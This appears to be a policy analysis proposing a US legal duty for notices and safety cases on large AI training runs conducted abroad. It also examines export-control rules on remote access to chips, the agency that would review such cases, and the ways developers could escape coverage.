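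The wording of the ENFORCE Act could have covered an American company training its own model in Norway, but the bill's sponsors were thinking about China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) gives the examples of American researchers working in Chinese labs and American labs collaborating with labs linked to the Chinese military. The Commerce Department might have made safety tests a condition of a licence, but the bill did not require them.

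Draft AI treaties are much stricter about training, but they leave each state to police its own jurisdiction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban models above 10^24 operations and require developers of models above 10^21 to show that they follow appropriate safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would set the same upper limit for a coalition led by the United States and China, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. *Article IV* (If Anyone Builds It), from a draft treaty that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would also require a report before a run starts.

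A state can have jurisdiction over its nationals abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) lists nationality among the recognised grounds for jurisdiction, though states invoke it less often than territory. Miotti's draft does not mention nationals abroad, though it borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges states to apply their criminal law to their citizens anywhere. Ansari, who writes about rules for inference, likewise assumes a national regulator has no authority outside its territory.

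### The duty in seven clauses

The numbers here are illustrative, and the agency could change the thresholds after public comment.

1. The duty binds any US person that conducts a covered run, and any foreign organisation whose staff do a substantial part of the run's work in the United States. An American executive at another foreign lab must refuse to approve a run above 10^26 operations without a written plan for tests, security and stopping, and must tell the agency within two days if the lab goes ahead anyway.
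2. A covered run is one in which the developer plans to spend more than 10^25 operations on a model. The total includes work at every site and all attempts that the model generates in reinforcement learning. Each further 10^25 operations on the same model requires a new notice.
3. Before starting, the developer gives notice of the maximum number of operations, the sites, the owners of the chips, the planned tests and the security measures. It must file again before exceeding the maximum.
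4. If the total will exceed 10^26 operations, the developer may not start until the agency accepts its safety case. The agency has 30 days to decide. The developer tests the model after each tenth of the planned computation, reports bad results within two days and stops if the agency orders it to.
5. A run by a wholly owned foreign subsidiary counts as the parent's own. A US person with more than half of the votes in any other foreign developer, or with the power to start, stop or change its run, must take all reasonable steps to make it meet these requirements. Before contributing weights, code, chips or staff to any other joint venture that will conduct covered runs, a US person must obtain rights to notice, tests, inspections and a halt.
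6. A US person that finances a covered run or supplies its chips must check that the developer has registered it. If the developer is foreign and has no duty to register, the US person reports the run instead. This clause applies to anyone who knows about the run or would have learned of it through a reasonable inquiry.
7. A developer that fails to give notice is liable even if its executives did not know the size of the run. The maximum fine is twice the rental value of the computation, or a fixed minimum if that is higher. Only deliberate violations are crimes.

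### Five cases

The cases in this table are invented, and all the companies in them are trying to obey the law.

| Case | Under the 2024 rule | If China were involved | Under the assembled duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in a rented data centre in Abu Dhabi | No duty | Still no duty if it only rented computing time in China | The developer gives notice and needs an accepted safety case |
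| The developer's wholly owned Emirati subsidiary conducts the same run | No duty | Banned if the developer set up a new Chinese subsidiary for it | The parent has the same duties as if it conducted the run |
| A joint venture trains a model of the same size in India. An American developer owns 40%, an Emirati firm owns 60%, and the chief scientist is American | No duty | Banned if the other partner were Chinese | The developer needs contractual rights, and the scientist must refuse to approve an inadequate plan |
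| An American fund invests $300 million in a Paris lab to pay for a large run | No duty | Banned if Chinese persons owned half of the lab | The fund reports the run |
| An American developer trains a model in Texas and continues with reinforcement learning in Norway | No duty | Banned if it set up a new Chinese subsidiary for the second phase | The developer files one notice and one safety case covering both sites |

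The 2024 rule covers none of the five cases. All of them involve a US person, but the rule also requires a listed kind of investment and, usually, a Chinese company on the other side. The fund's purchase of shares is a listed kind of investment, but the Paris lab is not Chinese. The other cases have no Chinese connection either, so they are not covered transactions. The October 2026 proposal would give the same results, because none of the host countries is a country of concern.

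The Abu Dhabi run is the simplest case for the assembled duty, but its speed is a problem. Like the earlier Abu Dhabi example, the run would last about 34 days, so a test would be due about every three and a half days. If a test went badly and the developer took the full two days to report it, the chips could complete another 1.7 × 10^25 operations, more than the amount that triggers a notice. The safety case should therefore commit the developer to pause the run after a bad result, before reporting it.

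Moving the run to a wholly owned subsidiary changes little. The agency would send a stop order to the US parent, which could lock the cluster, withdraw its engineers or dismiss the subsidiary's managers.

In the joint venture, an American developer that holds the passwords to the cluster has almost the same responsibility as a majority owner. If it has only a contractual right to halt the run, its partner could refuse to honour that right after a bad test, and the run might finish before an arbitrator had reviewed the dispute. A better contract would require a code from the developer before each new tenth of the computation could start. The American chief scientist, like the one in Paris, could report an unsafe run but might not be able to stop it.

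The fund is less directly involved in the training. At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10^26 operations, its $300 million would pay for a run of about 2 × 10^26. The fund would have to report what it learned about the run, but the lab would have no duty to the American agency. This gap may matter less in Paris than elsewhere, since European law covers the lab's model if the lab plans to sell it in Europe.

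Suppose the last developer uses 2.4 × 10^26 operations in Texas and 6 × 10^25 in Norway. Its safety case has to cover both phases before training starts in Texas. Security in Norway is more urgent than it would be for a new model, because the site would hold a very capable model from the first day. A thief early in the Abu Dhabi run would get nearly worthless weights. An inspector should check the Norwegian building before the developer sends the weights there.

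### Would Congress have to act?

The agency could probably collect notices without new legislation, but most of the other clauses would need a statute. The COINS Act would not be enough because it covers investments connected with countries of concern.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which the 2024 rule rests, is a poor fit because it requires a threat from abroad. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) explains two other limits. The president must first declare a national emergency, and may then regulate only dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Rented Emirati chips would probably meet the property requirement, but an American company's own chips in Texas normally would not. In the split run, the president might therefore be able to regulate the reinforcement learning in Norway but not the much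 larger first phase.

In February 2026, six justices held in *Learning Resources* that the power to "regulate" imports under the emergency act does not include a power to impose tariffs on them. The ruling has little direct effect on investment bans, because the act expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions. The act also mentions licences, so requiring a licence to use foreign chips would be closer to its wording than a tariff was.

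Another part of the ruling is more worrying for a safety duty based on emergency powers. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before a president uses a power of great economic or political importance. They recognised no exception for emergency statutes, and they objected that no president had used the act to impose tariffs before. Both points would count against a licensing system for American AI developers. But the other three considered the doctrine unnecessary, and three more justices dissented, so the ruling does not settle how the Court would treat such a system.

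On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order probably rested on export control law, a basis he found at least plausible. He thought export controls fit model weights best, and doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

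On this reasoning, Commerce could perhaps impose conditions when a developer sends finished weights from Texas to Norway. It would have a weaker claim over a new model in Abu Dhabi, since the weights would be created there. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review also found the order's legal basis odd. One provision Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals generally.

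Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would immediately obstruct a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that executive measures "can be undone as easily as they are made", so only legislation would bind the next administration. The notice requirement could probably start sooner, because Commerce could revive its 2024 reporting proposal under the Defense Production Act.

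Congress has written a comparable law before, for nuclear technology. The U.S. Department of Energy explains that its Part 810 rules cover people and companies under American jurisdiction who help produce special nuclear material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, outside the United States. They need the energy secretary's authorisation wherever they do the work, and the rules extend to subsidiaries they control. Part 810 is in some ways a better model for a training-run duty than Treasury's rule because it regulates technical work instead of investment.

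A developer might still challenge the prior-approval requirement as a restriction on free speech. The statute would be easier to defend if it limited the agency's authority to defined physical and security dangers and gave it no say over the opinions expressed in a model's output.

### Which agency could judge a safety case

Treasury knows how to process filings and trace investments, but it may have few people who can evaluate tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more technical expertise. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models" in the voluntary programme. The director bases that decision on classified tests of a model's cybersecurity capabilities, which would provide little evidence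 of whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers for funding and already have secure facilities. The paper acknowledges that another assessor would take more time and money.

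A similar division of work would suit safety cases. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce, could publish the criteria. A research centre could examine each case, and Commerce's export control bureau could make and enforce the decision. The bureau already issues licences and checks how foreign buyers use American goods. The Energy Department is the best alternative, because it already authorises nuclear work abroad and its laboratories employ weapons experts. It could advise Commerce on the most dangerous models even if it did not run the system.

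The criteria should be public, unlike those of the current voluntary programme. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the administration reportedly finalised that programme's framework in early August but declined to release it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the framework was still not public in mid-October. Some test details would have to stay secret, but a developer cannot write a good safety case without knowing what the agency expects it to prove.

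### Cost, competitors and host countries

A $5 million safety case would add just over 1% to the cost of a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which is about $420 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Delay could cost far more. By the Carnegie figures, a 200 MW site that stood idle during a 30-day review would lose nearly $400 million in revenue. Filing early would avoid most of that loss, so the duty's cost depends mainly on whether developers can plan a month ahead and whether the agency meets its deadline.

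Competitiveness is a more serious objection. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, warned against overly strict and broad AI export controls when it discussed the ENFORCE Act, and it could make a similar complaint about safety cases. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more optimistic, arguing in Lawfare that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. Limiting safety cases to runs above 10^26 operations would at least spare most companies.

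In 2025, two senators proposed a different response to foreign data centres, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. They wanted the Trump administration to encourage companies to keep most of their computing infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and to adopt strong security safeguards at overseas sites. Training at home would make inspections easier, but it would not ensure that the developer tested its model properly.

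Host governments might resist a foreign agency that could stop work in their data centres. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that, after Commerce's order to Anthropic, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Stopping a training run would be less disruptive, since nobody outside the company yet depends on the model, but it would still remind the host government that an American agency had power over a project on its soil.

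Conflicts over information would be harder to avoid. If Emirati law barred a data centre's owner from sharing its chip logs, an American developer might be unable to prove how much computation it had used. A safety case should identify this problem before the run begins. If the host country changed its law during the run, the developer should have to pause until the two governments agreed on a solution. Pausing could be expensive, so developers would have good reason to prefer countries that had already agreed to cooperate.

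Other countries could copy the duty. The United States would have little basis to object if the UAE demanded safety documents from Core42 about a model it trained in New York. A company could then face two reviews of the same run, unless the two governments accepted each other's reviews.

The case for notices is strong, because they cost little and the government would learn of large runs that it may now never hear about. Requiring safety cases only for training abroad is harder to justify, since there is no public evidence that any American developer trains frontier models there. The better argument for safety cases is that the largest runs could be dangerous anywhere. Congress should therefore require safety cases at home as well, or the law would mostly give American data centres an advantage over foreign ones.

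## Who would still escape, and which other controls could reach them

A law that required safety cases both at home and abroad would still need an American to hold responsible. The seven clauses apply to people in the United States and to Americans who conduct a training run, control the company that does, pay for it or supply its chips. Some foreign projects involve no such people, and some American developers could rearrange their business so that the clauses no longer applied to them.

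### Foreign projects with no American in charge

The largest gap is a foreign lab that trains a model with its own country's money and has no American executive. In that case there is no transaction for an investment rule to cover and nobody for a training-run duty to bind.

Europe already has the machines for such a project. European and German public money paid for JUPITER, a supercomputer in western Germany with about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly as fast as H100s. A European lab using the whole machine at 40% of peak speed would pass 10^25 operations in 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. Swiss public institutions did something similar on a smaller scale with Apertus, a model released in 2025 with 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so a successor twice the size would be large enough to require notice if an American developer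 trained it.

State-funded labs in the Gulf have sometimes depended on American suppliers. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model in 2023 on chips rented from Amazon, using about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. If the institute rented from Amazon again to train a model three times as large, Amazon would have to report the run under the sixth clause, but nobody would have to report it if the institute used chips owned by an Emirati company.

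Chinese developers can also avoid American chips. Zhipu AI announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. American law could do little about a large training run of that kind, so a safety duty would have to come from the Chinese government, perhaps under an agreement with the United States.

Nobody seems to have counted these projects, but the ownership figures cited earlier suggest a rough limit. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so at most 29% belonged to everyone else, including other American companies such as xAI. China's share is hard to measure because some of its chips arrived illegally. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If those chips resemble the ones at Øvrebø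 in Norway, they amount to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

Most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those in JUPITER, are still American designs. Export controls are therefore the most promising way to reach a project with no other American connection.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, export controls covered the sale of a chip but not the rental of its computing power. Commerce took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built a business on this by filling data centres in South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and selling the capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI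 chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

The rule that Commerce issued in November 2026 restricts this practice. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule, published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops. Commerce will judge licence applications case by case.

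"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance, or TPP, of more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take about four months to match the main training phase of DeepSeek-V3, and more than a year to reach 10^25 operations. The limit is low enough to cover any rented cluster on which a Chinese company could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Renting 700 chips at each of several sites would not avoid the limit if the sites were "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to work as one, because the rule adds linked data centres together. Sites without such links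 would be awkward to use for a single training run.

The rule's provisions take effect at different times. The dates below come from Morrison Foerster and AIAIAI.FYI.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect, including the licence requirements for new shipments |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments already on their way to arrive under the old rules |
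| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already provided significant computing power to the restricted companies must have a licence to continue |

Commerce could act this quickly because it used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges. Treasury, which runs the investment programme, has therefore already helped to write rules for foreign data centres, although the aim was to deny China computing power, not to make anyone train AI more carefully.

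### Turning a chip licence into a safety duty

The rule's most useful feature for training duties is that it applies to later changes in use. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese lab, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. Commerce could similarly license a large shipment on the safety condition that the owner registers any run above 10^25 operations on those chips, whoever the customer is.

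Commerce has attached conditions to chip sales before. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, either company could complete 10^26 operations in roughly a month. Neither is a US person, but both accepted American conditions because they wanted the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set similar conditions on certain sales to China, with a cap on volume and checks on the customer.

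Adding pathogen tests to the conditions would be a larger step but would fit a national security law reasonably well. A condition requiring general good practice in AI development would be harder to defend.

This method would work only where chips need a licence. Chips bound for the UAE or Saudi Arabia do, but those bound for Norway or Germany generally do not, so Commerce would have no licence to attach the condition to. The method would also miss chips that customers already have. Commerce's guidance earlier in 2026 on sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

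Strict conditions could also push foreign developers towards other suppliers. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese labs may respond to the November rule by training inside China and using foreign sites for inference. That would move their training to where American regulators can learn least about it. For a safety agency, this is a real drawback of using chips as leverage, and a reason to keep the conditions light enough that buyers accept them.

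### A record of American chips abroad

The November rule also contains the licence requirement mentioned earlier. It covers five countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, which Commerce considers more likely than most to let chips through to China. The exemption for US-based companies depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

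An American developer can therefore still train a model in Malaysia without a licence or a safety test. But the government will now have some record of how many new chips American companies receive in these countries. Suppose the reports show that 50,000 H100s have gone to one developer's site in Malaysia. That cluster could pass 10^25 operations in about six days. If the safety agency has received no notice from the developer after six months, it should ask what the chips have been doing. The developer might answer that they have been serving users, and could support this with usage logs.

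The statute would need to give the safety agency access to the reports, because export control law limits the disclosure of companies' filings. The record would also have two large gaps. It covers five countries, so it would omit new chips in Norway, and it starts in November 2026, so it would omit most of the chips Oracle probably already has in Batam. Congress could fill both gaps by requiring American developers to list all their large clusters abroad once a year.

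### American researchers at foreign labs

The duty would bind American executives who approve training runs at foreign labs, but not the American engineers who carry them out. A lab in Abu Dhabi could hire 50 researchers from California, have an Emirati manager approve its training runs, and have no obligations to the American agency. There is no public count of Americans working at foreign AI labs.

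Commerce has tried a stricter approach with chipmaking. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories, even if they only service the machines. In response, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Some people changed nationality instead. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as American in earlier annual reports and as Chinese in its 2024 report.

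Those responses suited a rule meant to keep expertise from China. Under a similar rule for AI safety, foreign labs would probably lose American engineers who might have noticed a dangerous test result and objected. That is another reason to exempt ordinary employees from the duty, even though some training runs with a largely American staff will escape it.

### Ventures with equal or minority American shares

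The fifth clause requires an American partner to negotiate safety rights before contributing to a joint venture that will conduct covered runs. Two real ventures show what this requirement could miss.

OpenAI and SoftBank each own half of SB OAI Japan, which sells AI services to Japanese companies. It has no public plans to train a frontier model. If it began training one, OpenAI would not count as its parent under the investment rule, because a parent must hold a majority of the votes. The clause would cover new contributions of weights or staff, but OpenAI might already have supplied everything the venture needed. Congress could address this by applying the clause whenever an existing venture first plans a covered run, and giving the American partner a few months to renegotiate.

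The other venture is in Saudi Arabia, where AMD and Cisco agreed in November 2025 to join Humain as minority partners in a company that would build data centres, starting with a 100 MW phase. At Øvrebø's ratio of chips to power, a site that size could pass 10^25 operations in about two and a half days. But the venture would rent its chips to customers and might never conduct a run itself, in which case the fifth clause would not apply to it. The sixth clause covers Americans who supply a run's chips, but a minority partner could say that the venture was the supplier.

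The remedy is to extend the sixth clause to such ventures. Before contributing chips or money, AMD and Cisco would have to get a contractual promise that the venture would ask every large customer for a registration number and report any customer without one. Humain might refuse, but it would then have to find another supplier of advanced chips.

### Weights trained abroad and licensed back

An American company can also avoid conducting a run by letting a foreign partner do it and then licensing the finished weights. Suppose a lab in Abu Dhabi spends its own money on a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. A company in Texas provides no staff, chips or code, and has no power to stop the run. It pays for a licence once the model is ready. None of the seven clauses would apply to the Texas company.

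American companies already build products on foreign models. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had published. Cursor had no role in Moonshot's training run, so a duty tied to training would not cover it. That gap would be hard to close without burdening ordinary users of published models.

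If the Texas company promises before the run to pay $200 million for the result, the law should treat the promise as financing, because the lab could borrow against it. The sixth clause would then require the company to report the run. A company that agrees to buy only after the run has ended should have a different duty. The law could require it to obtain the original developer's test results, or test the model itself, before using weights from a run above 10^26 operations. This duty would come too late to make the training safer, but it would give foreign developers that wanted American customers a reason to keep proper records.

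Export controls would do little here. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a control on the weights of certain advanced models, which could have covered some models trained abroad on American chips. Commerce never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the control, according to Morrison Foerster. In any case, the control was meant to restrict where weights went, and these weights would be coming into the United States. Commerce has separate powers over technology imported from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban the sale of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software. Those powers could apply to weights licensed from China, but not to weights from the UAE or France.

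### Could an American developer stop being American?

A developer could also try to escape by reincorporating abroad. Several organisations have changed their legal nationality or structure when American rules became inconvenient. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, moved from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020 after foreign members worried about American trade restrictions. The venture firm Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023, two months before Biden's order on outbound investment, that its Chinese business would become a separate company. Sequoia gave commercial reasons, but the split also took its American partners out of the Chinese deals that the order would soon address. Manus made a similar move from China to Singapore.

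The best evidence on whether companies would move their legal home to escape a rule comes from tax. Dozens of American companies have carried out "inversions", in which a company places itself under a foreign parent on paper while its managers stay where they are. The medical device maker Medtronic became Irish in 2015 but kept its operational headquarters in Minneapolis. Under limits Congress set in 2004, the tax authorities treat the new parent as American if the old shareholders own at least 80% of it and the group does little business in the parent's country. Companies adjusted their deals to stay below the 80% threshold until Treasury tightened the rules in April 2016. Within two days, Pfizer abandoned its $160 billion merger with the Irish company Allergan.

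These cases suggest that companies will move their legal address when it is cheap and the savings are large, and that a law can stop most of them if it doesn't depend on the address alone. The assembled duty partly does this, because it covers a foreign organisation whose staff do a substantial part of the run in the United States. But a developer incorporated in London could have its British staff operate chips in Texas. The first clause would not clearly cover that run, although the American cloud provider would have to report it. Congress should extend the duty to runs on chips in the United States, wherever the staff are.

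With that change, a developer would have to move its work as well as its registration, and the costs would be much higher.

A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would first have difficulty getting chips. About three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute is in the United States, and American companies own much of the rest. The developer's access to chips would also depend on the new parent's location. If it moved to Singapore, it would lose the exemption in the November rule and need licences for chips it could previously have received there without one. If it moved to London, it could still import chips to Britain without a licence, but it would have to find enough electricity and data centre space for them.

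Most of the key staff would also have to leave the country. If 500 researchers each wanted $1 million to move, the developer would pay $500 million, enough for 100 safety cases at the $5 million each assumed earlier. Some researchers would probably join a competitor in San Francisco instead.

The financial cost could be even larger. If the developer sold its models and other intellectual property to an independent foreign company at a gain of $100 billion, it would owe $21 billion in federal tax at the 21% rate, before deducting any past losses. The developer could also lose US government contracts. OpenAI faces another obstacle because it promised California's attorney general in 2025 that it would stay in the state.

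No large developer would pay this much to avoid filing notices or even safety cases, but one might consider it if the agency repeatedly refused to let it train its best models. Starting a new lab abroad is much cheaper than moving one, because there are no existing staff to move or assets to tax. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, co-founded AMI Labs in Paris, and the company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. There is no sign that safety rules influenced the choice of city. But at the rental price assumed earlier, that money would pay for seven runs of 10^26 operations, so a lab founded outside the United States can be large enough to matter.

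### Accepting another country's safety review

American law cannot cover all of these labs, so the United States would have to rely on other governments for some of them. One model for this is the investment rule's exception, in section 850.501(g), for deals involving countries with comparable measures.

For the exception to apply, the Treasury secretary must designate the country, after considering whether it is addressing the risks of outbound investment. The secretary must also decide which types of transaction the country's measures adequately cover. Treasury might accept a country's controls on share purchases, for example, but not its treatment of joint ventures. Treasury had not designated any country when the rule took effect.

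The same two steps would suit safety reviews. If an American developer trained a model in France, the agency could accept European evaluations of the model while sending its own inspector to check the building. The agency should first confirm that the foreign regulator applies a similar threshold, can stop a run, has enough qualified staff and will share its findings. At present, the agency could recognise very little beyond notices and some tests, because no country requires developers to have a safety case accepted before a large training run.

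The AI Diffusion Rule used a much blunter method, listing 18 foreign partners, including Norway, Japan and Taiwan, that were eligible for easier treatment. According to JD Supra, buyers in some transactions also had to promise not to transfer the chips outside the listed countries, even by renting out access. A list based on alliances makes sense for deciding who may have chips, but a close ally may lack an AI safety regulator. An agency that accepted reviews from such a country would give developers an easy place to avoid the duty.

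Recognition also has to be reversible. American and European aviation regulators normally rely heavily on each other's approval of new aircraft. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Europeans grounded it in March 2019, a day before the Americans did, and did their own review before letting it fly again. A safety agency should similarly be able to withdraw recognition for one model or one site without ending the whole agreement.

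### How far allies have gone with outbound rules

Allied governments have been slow to copy the American investment rule, which helps explain why Treasury has had so little to recognise under its exception. In January 2025 the European Commission recommended that member states review their companies' investments in foreign chip, AI and quantum firms, going back to 2021, and report in full by the end of June 2026. No EU-wide law restricts these investments.

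Other allies have partial controls, most of them older than the American programme:

- Britain can use its National Security and Investment Act of 2021 against some deals in which a British company puts technology or other assets into a foreign venture.
- Japan requires advance notice of outward investment in a few industries, such as weapons.
- South Korea controls the transfer abroad of technologies it considers essential to the nation.
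- Taiwan generally requires government approval for investment in mainland China, which makes it the strictest of the group.

Washington may try to speed this up. Rhodium Group says the broad economic security provisions in recent US trade deals are a likely source of leverage. Washington could ask for notices of large training runs in the same negotiations. The EU would be the easiest partner to start with, because its AI Act already makes developers report models above 10^25 operations if they plan to sell them in Europe. The UAE matters more for American developers' plans, and its need for American licences for the chips in Abu Dhabi gives it a strong reason to agree.
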